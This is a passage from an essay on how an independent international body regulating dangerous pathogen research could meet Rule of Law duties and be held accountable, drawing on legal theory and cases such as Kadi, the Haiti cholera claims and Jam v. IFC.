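Jeremy Waldron, another legal philosopher, argues that Fuller's list needs a matching list of procedures. He has in mind lawyers' demands that their detained clients be allowed to see the evidence against them and answer it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's typical list includes an impartial tribunal, a lawyer, the chance to question witnesses, and reasons that respond to the arguments. It explains that these procedures matter morally because a person, unlike a rabid animal or a dilapidated house, has her own view of how a rule applies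 to her, which officials should hear before they decide what to do.

The most demanding account comes from the South African lawyer Etienne Mureinik. Writing in 1994 about his country's interim constitution, he hoped it would replace a culture of authority with a culture of justification, in which a government's leadership rests on "the cogency of the case offered in defence of its decisions". Kai Möller, in *Justifying the culture of justification*, shows how radical this was. Mureinik wanted officials to justify every exercise of power, even when it infringed none of the rights listed in a constitution. They had to offer good reasons, and following the correct procedure or winning a majority vote was not enough. He gave the courts the main responsibility for insisting on this.

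David Dyzenhaus, a legal theorist who has written about Mureinik's work, applied similar ideas to international bodies. In common-law countries, judges developed administrative law to keep officials within the Rule of Law. In *The Rule of (Administrative) Law in International Law* (2005), Dyzenhaus argued that international law remains immature because international organisations have failed to provide such controls. Some United Nations officials fear that legal liability would make peacekeeping impossible, but this danger is probably exaggerated, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

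Brownsword wants stewards to observe a "culture of accountability and justification", so he appears to want more than Raz's version of the Rule of Law requires. But not every country accepts the wider version. Möller reports that the constitutional scholars Moshe Cohen-Eliya and Iddo Porat see Germany as the model of a culture of justification and the United States as mainly a culture of authority. The states that founded a steward could not rely on a shared understanding of Brownsword's phrase, so they would need to write the steward's duties into the treaty.

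### Brownsword's eight conditions

Brownsword's own list of conditions is for technological management, his term for controlling people through design. A speed limit forbids a driver to go faster, while a limiter in the engine prevents it. A steward might similarly require that DNA synthesisers, which make genetic material to order, cannot produce the genome of a listed virus. A biologist can break an ordinary rule and defend herself afterwards, but she cannot do that when the machine won't run. Brownsword proposes that technological management should meet eight conditions:

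1. It does not damage the commons.
2. It is consistent with the fundamental values of the community.
3. If it is part of a plan for managing risk, the public has openly debated the plan, and the plan is at least reasonable.
4. Regulators keep within the limits that the community has agreed.
5. People can find out who is accountable for it and how to hold them to account.
6. It restricts people no more than an equivalent rule would.
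7. It does not trick or trap people.
8. Private users meet the same standards and accept public scrutiny.

The ban on damaging the commons applies to a steward, as do the agreed limits, the clear lines of accountability and the ban on restricting more than a rule would. For example, if a programmer blocked every sequence that resembles a listed virus because that was easier than blocking the virus alone, vaccine researchers would lose access to harmless material that no rule forbids.

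Under the condition about traps, Brownsword would not punish someone who relied in good faith on a general assumption that anything a machine allows is lawful. A steward should probably prevent that assumption, because some dangerous sequences will get past any filter. It could warn users that an order is not permitted just because the machine fills it.

Private companies would make the synthesisers and write most of the software, so the condition about private users would also make the steward the public body that scrutinises those companies' controls.

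The condition about community values is harder to apply because humanity has no single constitution. The steward could respect the values of the community where a control operates, unless they conflict with protecting the commons. Brownsword suggests, for example, that a community committed to human rights might guarantee that anyone refused automatically can appeal to a human being.

A steward also cannot hold a public debate while a virus is escaping, but it can hold one before it adopts its general rules, when there is time to discuss how much danger justifies an order. Brownsword's test of reasonableness is weak, since a plan fails only if no rational regulator could adopt it in good faith. It resembles the English test of *Wednesbury* reasonableness, and Möller describes a continuing debate about replacing that test with proportionality. A steward could defend almost any amount of caution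 under a reasonableness test this weak, so it should have to meet the stricter test of proportionality.

### An order to stop an experiment

Together, these accounts support nine duties: a defined mandate, published rules, notice, a hearing, evidence, reasons, proportionality, equal treatment and review. An invented case shows how they would work.

A university laboratory has a licence to study a lethal bat virus in ferrets. It told the steward that the virus could not spread through the air, but four of the six healthy ferrets in nearby cages have caught it. An inspector also finds a faulty air filter. The steward wants to stop the experiment.

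The steward first has to check that it has the power to close the laboratory. Its treaty lets it halt research that creates a real risk of a pandemic. It is not allowed to close the laboratory on the grounds that the experiment is cruel to ferrets or wastes money, even if its staff believe both.

The order must also rest on a rule that the laboratory could have read beforehand. A list of forbidden viruses is predictable but misses new ones, while a ban on "unreasonably dangerous" research covers everything but leaves scientists unsure what is banned. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same choice in traffic law, where a legislature can set a numerical speed limit or tell people to drive at a reasonable speed. The steward in this case has published a list, a general standard for anything not on it, and an offer to advise scientists in writing before they start. It has also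 published a rule that work must stop if a virus spreads between mammals in a way the licence did not provide for.

A regulator normally gives notice before it acts, but here a delay could let the virus escape. The steward issues a written order on Monday that takes effect at once and lasts fourteen days. The order cites the rule, describes the sick ferrets and the filter, and gives the date of a hearing. Staff may still feed the animals, keep samples frozen and analyse their data. They have three days to sterilise the waste, because their equipment cannot do it faster and Fuller's principles rule out impossible demands. The steward does not punish them for work they did under a valid licence. They must obey the order while they contest it, because Brownsword treats the Rule of Law as a compact in which citizens respect decisions that officials were authorised to make.

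The hearing takes place on the tenth day, before panel members who had no part in the original order. The laboratory brings a lawyer and its own virologist, who may question the inspector. The laboratory's government may attend, but the scientists and nearby residents have a stronger claim to speak. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that states do not need protection from international power the way individuals need protection from governments.

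The virologist has evidence that the steward lacked. A technician handled two of the four infected ferrets without changing gloves, so those two may have caught the virus by touch. That leaves only the other two as evidence that the virus spreads through the air. Only the laboratory's staff knew about the gloves, so the steward could easily have missed this without a hearing.

In its written decision, the panel has to answer the point about the gloves and cannot just say that the risk was too high. It finds that the other two infections have no better explanation than spread through the air, and that the faulty filter makes such spread more dangerous.

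The panel then applies the proportionality test, which in Möller's account has four steps. The measure must have a legitimate goal, it must contribute to that goal, no less restrictive measure may work equally well, and the harm to the person affected must not outweigh the benefit. A permanent ban would contribute to safety, but moving the work to a building with stronger containment would be less restrictive. The panel therefore stops work with live virus in the present building, allows work with harmless fragments, and invites an application to resume elsewhere. Its order expires after six months unless the steward proves its case again.

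A laboratory in another country is running almost the same experiment, and that country pays a fifth of the steward's budget. The steward must stop that experiment too, or point to a relevant difference, such as working filters. Either laboratory can ask a court or panel outside the steward to cancel the decision.

### Evidence that is dangerous to publish

The laboratory in this case already knows what it did to the virus, so the steward can give it full reasons. Publishing those reasons would be dangerous, but the steward can publish a shorter decision that covers the rule, the filter and the outcome and leaves out the genetic details.

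It is harder to be fair when the laboratory does not know the evidence either. Suppose another research group has secretly told the steward that a small further change would make the virus much deadlier. Explaining the concern would teach the laboratory's staff how to make a worse virus, but without an explanation they cannot show that the other group made a mistake.

Britain faces a similar problem in national security cases, where it uses special advocates. These are lawyers with security clearance who see the secret evidence and challenge it on behalf of someone who cannot. Once they have seen it, they can hardly communicate with that person. In *A and Others v United Kingdom* (2009), a case about suspected terrorists held without trial, the European Court of Human Rights accepted the system only if the detainee knew enough about the allegations to give his advocate useful instructions.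 It was unfair to rely decisively on secret evidence if he had received only general assertions.

A steward could copy this arrangement, but the advocate would need help from a scientist with security clearance, since few lawyers could find the flaw in a virology experiment. The laboratory would receive a summary such as "another group reports that a related change increases the death rate", without learning which change. It could then at least argue that its own work would never produce anything similar. Losing a project is less serious than losing one's liberty, so a summary too vague to justify detention might still justify a short halt.

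Secret rules are harder to defend than secret evidence, because scientists can't comply with rules they don't know. But a precise list of forbidden mutations might show someone how to make a dangerous pathogen. The steward could publish the general rule, such as a ban on changes that help a virus spread between mammals, and give the detailed list only to licence holders who need it.

The steward should not make the final decision on what to keep secret, because it could use that power to hide its own errors. An outside reviewer needs to see everything and be able to order publication. Each restriction should lapse after a fixed period unless the steward justifies it again, since information that is dangerous today may be in textbooks in five years.

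These arrangements do not fully satisfy the duty to give reasons. In an introduction to a collection on risk regulation, Allio observes that people are no longer content to be told how regulators choose between options and want to be shown. The steward can show the most dangerous evidence only to the reviewer. Everyone else has to trust the reviewer, which falls short of the society Mureinik wanted, where people did not have to take power on trust. This is still much better than having to trust the steward alone.

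### How much proof is enough?

In an ordinary civil case, a claimant has to show that her version of events is more likely than not. A steward could never meet this standard if it had to prove that an experiment would probably cause a pandemic. The chance might be only one in 10,000, which is still much too high. The steward can, however, prove in the ordinary way that the filter failed and that the virus probably spread through the air. It then has to explain why these facts make the danger unacceptable.

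Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, advises American agencies against using the precautionary principle, which permits action against an extreme threat whose probability nobody knows. One strict version tells regulators to choose the option with the least bad worst outcome. It would reject a hypothetical heart drug that would probably save thousands of lives but has a 0.001 per cent chance of a serious danger that the trials missed. It also does not help when every option carries some risk of a pandemic. Phillips-Robins argues that restricting the principle to plausible threats does not help much, because regulators need probabilities to decide what is plausible, and if they have probabilities they can weigh costs and benefits instead.

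Beyleveld and Brownsword's regulator, by contrast, has no probabilities to work with. Phillips-Robins replies that regulators who must decide always act as if they had some. Suppose that halting the ferret experiment costs $20 million and a pandemic would cost $10 trillion. The cost of halting equals the expected cost of a pandemic when the chance of a pandemic is one in 500,000. A steward that halted the work based only on these costs would be acting as if the chance were higher than that.

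He is right that the steward cannot avoid the choice. But we can infer from its choice only what it must have assumed, and because the steward has to justify itself, it needs evidence for that assumption. The calculation is still useful at a hearing, because the two sides can sensibly argue about whether the chance of a pandemic is above or below one in 500,000, even though nobody can establish the exact figure.

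They may still disagree enormously. One expert might put the chance at one in 10,000 and another at one in 10 million. If the steward gives them equal weight, the combined chance is about one in 20,000 and the expected loss is about 500 million dollars, 25 times the cost of halting the work. The steward would halt it even if it gave the more worried expert only a 2 per cent chance of being right.

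So a steward can close a laboratory on the basis of one alarming estimate, and the larger the feared loss, the less likely it has to be. Phillips-Robins cites Judge Richard Posner's minimum estimate of the cost of human extinction, $600 trillion. At that figure, a one in 30 million chance of extinction would be enough. Philosophers call it fanaticism when tiny chances of enormous harm dominate every decision.

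Phillips-Robins thinks regulators should start out sceptical of extraordinary claims and give little weight to very uncertain estimates. When a calculation depends on a tiny chance of a vast loss, he would also require a convincing case in words. For the steward, this would mean describing how the disaster could happen and producing some evidence for each step. The worried expert in the ferret case can do that by pointing to the infected animals and the broken filter. Someone who says only that nobody can rule out disaster has not made such a case, however large the possible loss.

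The laboratory cannot rely on a good safety record alone. Pandemics follow a fat-tailed distribution, in which extreme events are much more common than everyday experience suggests. Phillips-Robins illustrates this with share prices. If monthly changes in the main American index had followed a bell curve, its largest monthly rise in 150 years would have been about 16 per cent, but it was 50.3 per cent. Similarly, a few pandemics account for most pandemic deaths, so a long run of harmless laboratory accidents is weak evidence of how bad the worst one could be.

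The steward should probably need more proof as an order becomes longer and harder to reverse. For a fourteen-day halt, a credible account of the danger and some supporting evidence should be enough. For a six-month halt, the steward should have to show that the main facts are more likely true than not. To ban the research permanently or destroy irreplaceable samples, it should need strong evidence and a comparison with the risks of losing the research. The experts' combined estimate of the chance that the research would cause a pandemic is one in 20,000. If the research had a one in 10,000 chance of preventing an equally bad pandemic, a permanent ban would be more dangerous than allowing the work.

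A steward must also justify decisions not to act. Phillips-Robins notes that the US Supreme Court has sometimes let agencies treat small, uncertain risks of disaster as zero. He thinks they should not be allowed to dismiss a risk only because its probability falls below an arbitrary threshold. If the steward had let the ferret experiment continue, the laboratory's neighbours could reasonably have asked it to explain that decision.

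### Proportionality when the commons comes first

The last step of the proportionality test weighs the harm a measure does against its benefit. Brownsword's ranking appears to settle that step in advance, in favour of the commons. A steward might therefore conclude that it is not bound by proportionality.

But the other steps still apply under this ranking. The steward must show that the threat is really to the commons and that its order would reduce that threat. It must also choose the less restrictive of two equally effective measures, because this spares the laboratory an unnecessary burden without making anyone less safe.

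Two measures are almost never exactly equally effective. A better building might remove 99.9 per cent of the danger, while a ban would remove all of it. If the steward had to count every difference, it would always choose the ban. "Equally effective" therefore has to mean that both measures bring the risk below a published limit. That limit would also supply the threshold that Brownsword's ranking lacks.

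The final weighing also matters because Brownsword warns that a successful technical fix could narrow people's freedom to act. That freedom is a condition of agency and so, like survival, part of the commons. Giving the commons priority therefore cannot settle a conflict between the two.

Suppose the steward responds to the ferret case by proposing to read the private messages of every biologist in the world, expecting this to lower the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 10 in 10,000 to 9 in 10,000. Biologists would soon learn to avoid certain subjects, even with friends. The steward would then be reducing the freedom of thought and speech that it exists partly to protect. Brownsword quotes the legal scholar Frank Pasquale's concern that mass data collection may slowly narrow "the range of tolerable thought and behaviour".

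The surveillance would impose a certain and possibly permanent loss of freedom in return for a one in 10,000 reduction in yearly risk. The argument that existence must always come first, because the dead have no agency, would be stronger if the alternative were certain extinction. Some people would still accept the surveillance, and Brownsword's scheme doesn't show that they are wrong. But the steward would at least have to show that the reduction was real, that no narrower measure would achieve it, and that it could undo the surveillance later.

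The order against the laboratory passes this test easily. Its scientists lose one project but can still plan their lives and do other research. A synthesiser that blocks a short list of viruses probably passes too. Biologists can no longer choose for themselves to leave those viruses alone, but they still have plenty of other opportunities to act well.

Predictability is one of the conditions of agency that a steward is supposed to protect, which is another reason the steward cannot set legality aside as a lesser interest. Raz valued the Rule of Law because it treats people as capable of planning their future. One unexplained closure would not threaten the commons, but if a steward regularly closed laboratories and companies under secret or changing rules, people in many fields could no longer plan their work.

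### Why independence strengthens the duties

A minister who closes a laboratory can say that voters chose her government and can remove it. Möller argues that, because people reasonably disagree about politics, anyone affected by a law is entitled to a justification of its substance as well as a vote. A steward cannot offer the vote, so its claim to obedience depends much more on the quality of its reasons.

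Written reasons also help keep value judgements under political control, as Dahl wanted. Suppose the steward explains that it closed the laboratory because it estimated that the danger exceeded the limit in its treaty. Governments that consider the limit too strict can then try to renegotiate it, and scientists who dispute the estimate can challenge it. If the steward reports only that its experts were worried, neither group can tell whether to object to the limit or the estimate.

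The same duties can help a steward stay independent. A government that wanted to protect its own laboratory could still apply private pressure, as Nixon did to the Federal Reserve, but a sympathetic official would not be enough, because the steward would have to publish a decision explaining why two sick ferrets and a broken filter had closed another laboratory but not the government's.

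## Who could hold an international steward to account?

If the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission closes a reactor without good reason, the operator can ask a federal court to cancel the order, and Congress can question the commissioners and cut the agency's budget. An international steward would not answer to any parliament, and national courts would usually have to dismiss a case against it. It would answer mainly to the governments that created it, and Brownsword wanted to limit their influence.

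International organisations are normally immune from lawsuits in national courts. A 1946 convention makes the UN immune from every form of legal process unless it waives that immunity, and many later organisations have similar terms in their treaties. Immunity is useful because a government whose laboratory the steward had closed could otherwise get its own judges to reverse the order. But it also protects a steward that has been careless or dishonest.

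The steward's staff can usually take a complaint to an employment tribunal, as Bustani did, but a scientist whose laboratory the steward has closed is not an employee and may have no court or tribunal to appeal to.

European judges have put some pressure on international organisations to offer people an alternative to national courts. *The Emergence of Global Administrative Law* (Kingsbury, Krisch and Stewart, 2005) discusses *Waite and Kennedy v. Germany* (1999), in which two workers complained that German courts had refused to hear their employment claim against the European Space Agency. The European Court of Human Rights upheld the agency's immunity, partly because the workers had other options, including the agency's own procedures. An organisation that offers no alternative therefore has a weaker claim to immunity in Europe.

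### Governments or the people affected

*Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics* (Grant and Keohane, 2005) describes two common views of who has the right to hold an official to account. The delegation model gives this right to those who entrusted the official with power, while the participation model gives it to those affected by the official's decisions.

Voters in a democracy both grant the government its power and are affected by how it is used, so an election makes the government accountable to both groups at once. In an international organisation, the two groups are different people. Grant and Keohane point out that a World Bank accountable to the US Treasury secretary is not the same as one accountable to poor people. A steward would similarly get its power from governments, but its decisions would affect scientists, companies and everyone who might die in a pandemic.

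The participation model is hard to apply to a steward because a steward's decisions affect everyone alive and people not yet born, and there is no world electorate to speak for them. Grant and Keohane observe that if being affected were enough to justify taking part, anyone who bought petrol could join OPEC's meetings.

In the delegation model, the body given power is either an agent, which has to do what its principals want, or a trustee, which uses its own judgement and answers only for whether it performed its duties faithfully. Judges are trustees, and they sometimes have a duty to resist the people who appointed them. An independent steward would have to be a trustee too. Governments could then ask whether it had kept to its mandate and followed its rules, but they could not punish it merely because they disliked the result.

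Grant and Keohane found seven accountability mechanisms at work in world politics. Four rely mostly on delegation:

- Hierarchical: superiors discipline their subordinates.
- Supervisory: member states oversee an organisation and its head.
- Fiscal: funders demand reports and can withhold money.
- Legal: courts decide whether officials obeyed the law.

The other three involve participation:

- Market: investors and consumers take their money elsewhere.
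- Peer: similar organisations stop cooperating with one that behaves badly.
- Public reputational: an organisation loses the good opinion of the wider public.

On this broad view, bodies like the World Bank are more accountable than most companies and campaign groups. But they answer mainly to powerful states. A steward could therefore be highly accountable and still do whatever its largest funder wanted.

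Accountability operates after the event, although the fear of punishment may deter misconduct beforehand. Grant and Keohane count impeaching a president as accountability, but not a veto, which stops an action before it happens. If a steward wrongly closes a laboratory, a court can reopen it and award compensation. If it wrongly licenses an experiment that starts a pandemic, dismissing its head will do little to repair the harm. People who think a licence is dangerous therefore need to be able to challenge it before the work begins.

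### Administrative law beyond the state

Kingsbury and colleagues argue that much of what international bodies do is administration, since these bodies make detailed rules and decide individual cases as national agencies do. They use the term "global administrative law" for the principles and practices that make such bodies transparent, let people participate, require the bodies to give reasons for their decisions, and allow those decisions to be reviewed.

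In 2005 they called this field embryonic, and the right to appeal varied across their examples. Athletes punished by anti-doping authorities could appeal to the Court of Arbitration for Sport. But when international officials governed Kosovo and East Timor, residents had no right to take those officials' decisions to an independent body stronger than an ombudsperson.

National courts have sometimes reviewed the acts of international officials. The 1995 peace agreement gave Bosnia a High Representative, an international official with the final say on how to carry out the agreement. In 2000 Bosnia's Constitutional Court decided that it could review his acts when he was in effect doing the job of a national official, as he had when he imposed a law on the border service. A national court might use the same reasoning to review the decisions of a steward that issued licences in place of a national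 agency.

National legal systems often hold security agencies and central banks to lower standards of accountability, and Kingsbury and colleagues urge caution about copying these exceptions internationally. A steward could claim both exceptions, because it would hold dangerous secrets and need protection from short-term politics. But special advocates can test secret evidence, so secrecy does not justify a complete exemption from review.

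Stewart (2014), in *Addressing Problems of Disregard in Global Regulatory Governance*, finds that global regulators tend to favour powerful states and well-organised businesses over weaker groups, whom he calls the disregarded. Regulators also neglect interests outside their specialised missions. A steward would correct some of this neglect by protecting future people. But it might pay too little attention to patients waiting for a treatment, or to a poor country with only one virology laboratory.

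Stewart uses a stricter definition of accountability, under which an identifiable person must have the authority to demand an account and obtain a remedy. He therefore excludes markets, peers and reputation, though he thinks they can be powerful influences. A newspaper that embarrasses a steward, for example, has no authority to demand an account from it. He keeps the hierarchical, supervisory, fiscal and legal mechanisms and adds elections, which most global bodies don't have.

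Members and funders control the hierarchical, supervisory and fiscal accountability mechanisms in most of the important bodies. Stewart therefore considers legal review the most promising option for people whose interests those bodies disregard, since a person can sue to protect a legal right even if she never gave the organisation any power. He also notes that review, like the duties to give notice and reasons, makes it harder for powerful states to dictate particular decisions, so it could make a steward more accountable without giving those states more control over it.

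### Kadi and the UN's sanctions list

In October 2001 a committee of the UN Security Council listed Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, as an associate of Osama bin Laden. Every UN member had to freeze his money. The European Union did so by regulation, without showing him any evidence or giving him a chance to reply.

Kadi challenged the regulation. In 2005 a lower European court ruled that it had almost no power to review a measure that carried out a Security Council resolution. The EU's highest court reversed this decision in September 2008 (*The Court Annuls the Council Regulation Freezing Mr Kadi and Al Barakaat's Funds*, Court of Justice of the European Communities, 2008). It held that judges must review all European measures for compatibility with fundamental rights, and that this regulation violated Kadi's rights to a defence, to judicial review and to property. The judges emphasised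 that they were reviewing only the European regulation, and the UN resolution remained binding in international law.

The court accepted that the authorities could not warn Kadi in advance, because he might have moved the money, but held that they should have given him their reasons as soon as possible afterwards. It also left the freeze in place for up to three months so that they could correct their mistakes. A tribunal reviewing a steward would also need the power to leave a flawed order in place temporarily, because an order with a serious legal flaw may still be keeping a dangerous virus contained.

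In November 2008 the European Commission put Kadi back on the list. He sued again, a lower court annulled the new measure in 2010, and in July 2013 the highest court dismissed the appeals. Its press release, *The Court dismisses the appeals against the General Court's 'Kadi II' judgment* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2013), explains that the EU could not impose the measures without evidence that he was involved in terrorism. The first judgment had already given him a right to reasons. According to the case note *Commission v. Kadi*, most of the reasons were now detailed enough for him to answer, but the authorities had produced nothing to support the allegations when he denied them.

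Lawsuits like this one also changed the UN's procedures. Kingsbury and colleagues describe an earlier European case brought by three Swedish citizens of Somali descent. Soon after it began, the sanctions committee removed two of them from the list and let others ask to be removed, though only through a government. In December 2009 the Security Council created an independent Ombudsperson, who could receive requests directly from people on the al-Qaeda list, gather information from governments and report to the committee.

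At first a single committee member could block a removal. In June 2011 the Security Council changed the rule. When the Ombudsperson recommended removal, the name now came off the list after 60 days unless all 15 committee members agreed to keep it or one of them referred the case to the Council. The committee did not overturn any such recommendation in the following decade.

The Ombudsperson has real influence but is not a court and does not decide whether a listing was lawful. Most of the UN's other sanctions lists have no Ombudsperson, and the position was vacant for almost a year in 2017 and 2018. European Sanctions' *The ECJ's judgment in Kadi II* (2013), a post on a barrister's blog, notes that an adviser to the European court wanted it to review listings less closely now that the Ombudsperson existed. The judges refused because the office still did not provide effective judicial protection.

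The UN lifted its restrictions on Kadi in 2012, eleven years after listing him, according to The Peninsula, a Qatari newspaper. A laboratory would probably not survive a closure that long, so a steward's tribunal would need strict deadlines.

The European judges had leverage because the UN relied on European law to freeze the money. If a steward relied on governments to close laboratories, their courts would have the same leverage over it, which could be dangerous. A critical commentary, *European Commission et al. v. Kadi (E.C.J.)* (2017), argues that the 2013 judgment opened a major gap in the system of UN sanctions. Sanctions can still do some good when one region ignores them, but a single laboratory that stays open can start a pandemic. *Waite and Kennedy* and *Kadi* both suggest that a steward could reduce this risk by having a proper tribunal of its own, which would give national courts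 better grounds to leave its decisions alone.

### The Haiti cholera claims

In October 2010 cholera broke out in Haiti near a camp of UN peacekeepers from Nepal, where the disease was circulating. Sewage from the camp had entered a tributary of the country's main river. The epidemic killed nearly 10,000 people and made about 800,000 ill. Experts appointed by the UN secretary-general later concluded that people associated with the camp were the most likely source.

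The 1946 convention requires the UN to provide a way to settle private claims against it. The UN had agreed with Haiti that a commission would hear such claims, but it never set one up. In 2011 lawyers for about 5,000 victims asked the UN for compensation. It replied in 2013 that it could not receive the claims because they would involve a review of political and policy matters. The chemical weapons organisation had used a similar argument against Bustani, but he had a tribunal that could reject it, whereas in Haiti the UN itself decided whether the argument was valid.

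The victims then sued in New York, arguing that the UN could not claim immunity under the convention after failing to provide the settlement procedure that the same convention required. In August 2016 a federal appeals court dismissed the case. It held that the UN's duty to settle claims was not a condition of its immunity, so the UN remained immune even if it had broken that duty.

Publicity achieved a little more. In December 2016 Ban Ki-moon, the secretary-general, apologised to Haitians for the UN not doing enough about the epidemic. The UN announced a plan to raise 400 million dollars to fight cholera and help the victims, but donors gave only a small part of it. Donations were voluntary, so the victims had no right to any of the money.

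The UN had reason to fear liability. Lawyers for the Haitian victims asked for $50,000 for each person who had fallen ill. For 800,000 people, that would come to $40 billion, about five times the annual budget for all UN peacekeeping at the time. A steward could also cause enormous losses, for instance by delaying a vaccine that turned out to be safe. Its founders could limit the compensation for each person, or create a fund to which every member had to contribute. Either would leave victims with more than Haitians got from the UN's promise of claims hearings, which it could ignore.

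### Jam and the World Bank Inspection Panel

The International Finance Corporation (IFC), the part of the World Bank Group that finances private companies, lent 450 million dollars for a coal-fired power plant in Gujarat, India. Local farmers and fishermen, including Budha Ismail Jam, sued the IFC in Washington in 2015. They claimed that the plant had damaged their water, air and fisheries, and that the IFC had failed to enforce the environmental conditions of its loan. The IFC's internal watchdog had already criticised the corporation's supervision of the project but could not order compensation.

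Lower courts dismissed the case because they thought the IFC had almost complete immunity. In February 2019 the US Supreme Court disagreed by seven votes to one. A 1945 statute gives international organisations the same immunity as foreign governments, and the Court held that this meant the immunity governments have today. Since 1976 people have been able to sue foreign governments in American courts over some commercial activities, so they could now sue some international organisations too.

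Jam and his neighbours still lost when the case returned to the lower courts. The judges decided that the suit was essentially about conduct in India, so the exception for commercial activity in the United States did not apply. In 2022 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case again.

*Jam v. International Finance Corporation* would be even less useful against a steward. A bank makes loans, as private companies do, but a steward exercises public power when it closes a laboratory or refuses a licence. A supplier might be able to sue a steward over an unpaid bill, but a scientist whose research it had stopped could not. The ruling also does not affect organisations that have fuller immunity under their own treaties, such as the UN.

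The World Bank Inspection Panel is easier for affected people to use. The Bank's board created it in 1993 after fierce criticism of a dam project on India's Narmada River. Two or more people who believe a Bank project is harming them can ask the panel to investigate whether staff followed the Bank's policies, such as those on the environment and resettlement. The panel's three members serve a single five-year term and may not work for the Bank afterwards, so they have less reason to please its managers.

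The World Bank Inspection Panel's first major case concerned the Arun III dam in Nepal. The Bank withdrew from the project in 1995 after the panel had examined complaints from local people. But Kingsbury and colleagues explain that the panel can only report and recommend, and that it tests projects mainly against the Bank's policies rather than international law in general. The Bank's board also has to approve a full investigation. Governments tolerate the panel partly because it helps the board control the Bank's managers. People harmed by a policy that the board supports can expect less from the panel.

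A similar panel would suit complaints that a steward had been too lenient. A laboratory closed by the steward has lawyers and a strong reason to sue. The neighbours of an uninspected laboratory may have neither, but they could show a panel that the steward had missed inspections its own rules required. The panel should be able to investigate without the approval of the steward or its members, and to refer urgent cases to a tribunal.

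### The 2011 Articles

The UN's International Law Commission, a group of legal experts who help develop and codify international law, adopted its Articles on the Responsibility of International Organizations in 2011. The basic principle is that an organisation that breaks one of its international obligations is responsible for the breach and must make full reparation. It cannot use its own internal rules as an excuse.

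Under the Articles, a government that uses an organisation to do something that would be unlawful for the government itself can be responsible too. A state that asked a steward to spy on its biologists, for example, could still be responsible for breaching its human rights obligations. Members are also supposed to give the organisation the means to meet its obligations, which would have been relevant in Haiti if anyone had established that the UN owed compensation.

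The Articles are not a treaty, and several organisations objected that they apply the same rules to very different bodies with too little practice to support them. Their rules on who can claim against an organisation are written for states and other organisations, and they leave any rights of individuals to other law. The Articles would help a judge who already had the power to hear a case against a steward, but they don't create a court or remove immunity, so they would not give a closed laboratory or a sick villager a way to bring one.

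### Checks that leave decisions with the steward

The table applies Grant and Keohane's mechanisms to a steward. It separates an international tribunal from national courts and adds a complaints panel.

| Mechanism | What it checks | Who controls it | How it could be abused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | Conduct of inspectors and other staff | The steward's head | The head punishes staff who disagree |
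| Supervisory | General policy and leadership | Member states | States threaten the head over one decision |
| Fiscal | Spending | Governments and other funders | A funder withholds money to protect its own laboratory |
| Legal: international tribunal | Legality of orders and licences | Judges appointed under the treaty | States choose loyal judges, or companies use appeals to delay |
| Legal: national or regional courts | How an order takes effect in their territory | Judges of one state or region | Judges shield local laboratories |
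| Complaints panel | Whether the steward followed its own rules | Panel members, and anyone who can block an inquiry | States block inquiries, or opponents flood the panel with complaints |
| Peer | Quality of scientific work | Scientists and other regulators | Researchers protect their own field |
| Public reputational | Decisions that people can see | Press, campaigners and the public | Campaigners spread false alarms |
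| Market | Very little, since a steward sells nothing | Companies and investors | Companies threaten to move to a country with weaker rules |

A tribunal and a complaints panel do the most to check a steward without returning its decisions to governments. A government could appeal against an order, but it would have to prove a legal error, just as a small laboratory would. Governments would still influence who became a judge. Long terms without reappointment would weaken that influence, because a judge could not earn a second term by pleasing a government.

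The tribunal should cancel unlawful decisions and send them back to the steward. If the judges made their own estimates of the danger in every case, they would become a second steward with less scientific knowledge. They could insist that the steward answer the main objections and use evidence that a competent scientist could accept. As with the ferret laboratory, an order should stay in force during an appeal, or a rich company could keep a dangerous laboratory open by continuing to litigate.

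People who fear that the steward is too permissive need equal access to the tribunal. Letting everyone in the world sue would overwhelm it, but a public advocate could bring the strongest cases and challenge a licence before the experiment started. Stewart observes that well-funded groups can put more resources into procedures that are formally open to everyone. An advocate with a secure budget would reduce that advantage.

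Member states can safely supervise general rules. For example, they could lower the acceptable level of risk for every laboratory but could not exempt a single laboratory. A government that wanted a favour would then have to extend it to everyone, including its rivals, which makes the favour less attractive.

Fiscal accountability is useful if auditing is separate from funding. An outside auditor with no power to cut off a steward's income can still discover that the steward has wasted money. Private funders need the same limits as governments, because a foundation or company that paid for a steward's inspections could also threaten to stop paying. Durkee, Block-Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Who Governs the Global Commons*, note that large foundations now help to fund the World Health Organization.

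Peers and the public can notice mistakes that lawyers miss, but they should not be able to force a decision. Grant and Keohane describe Greenpeace's 1995 campaign against Shell's plan to sink the Brent Spar, an oil installation in the North Sea. The campaign badly damaged Shell's reputation, but Greenpeace later admitted that it had greatly overestimated the oil on board, and an independent certification body broadly confirmed Shell's figures. A steward should have to answer a public warning with reasons, but it should keep its decision if the warning proves wrong.

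### Removing a steward

Members need the power to remove a steward who is corrupt or no longer able to do the job, because cancelling a decision leaves the steward in office. As the judgment in Bustani's favour showed, they must not be able to use this power at will. One way to distinguish misconduct from an unwelcome decision is to ask whether the complaint would still justify removal if the steward had decided the other way.

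A steward who secretly takes money from a company and then approves its licence has committed misconduct, even if the experiment is safe. Taking the money would still be misconduct if she had refused the licence. Suppose another steward closes a powerful country's laboratory after a fair hearing, and most experts think he was too cautious. Nobody would be calling for his removal if he had left the laboratory open, so the country should appeal the decision rather than seek his removal. If it wins, the laboratory reopens and the steward stays in office.

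A steward who ignores the tribunal's ruling has broken his duty. Losing an appeal and complying shows only that he made a mistake, though repeated mistakes may show incompetence. An independent panel could judge his competence from a large sample of his work, including decisions that no government complained about, so that one country's grievance did not determine the result.

Governments may also use real misconduct as a pretext for removing a steward. For example, a government that resents one of a steward's decisions may investigate his travel expenses and find that he overclaimed. He should still be punished even if his accuser has a bad motive, but repayment or a reprimand may be enough. The panel should apply the same penalty it would give a steward whom nobody wanted to remove.

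International courts keep governments from removing judges on their own. The International Court of Justice can dismiss a judge only if all the other judges agree that he or she no longer meets the conditions of the office. This gives governments no direct role, though judges may be reluctant to act against a colleague. At the International Criminal Court, member states can remove a judge by a two-thirds vote, but only if two thirds of the other judges have recommended it. Stewards in a small group would probably know one another too well to investigate a colleague impartially, so outside judges would be better placed to establish the facts.

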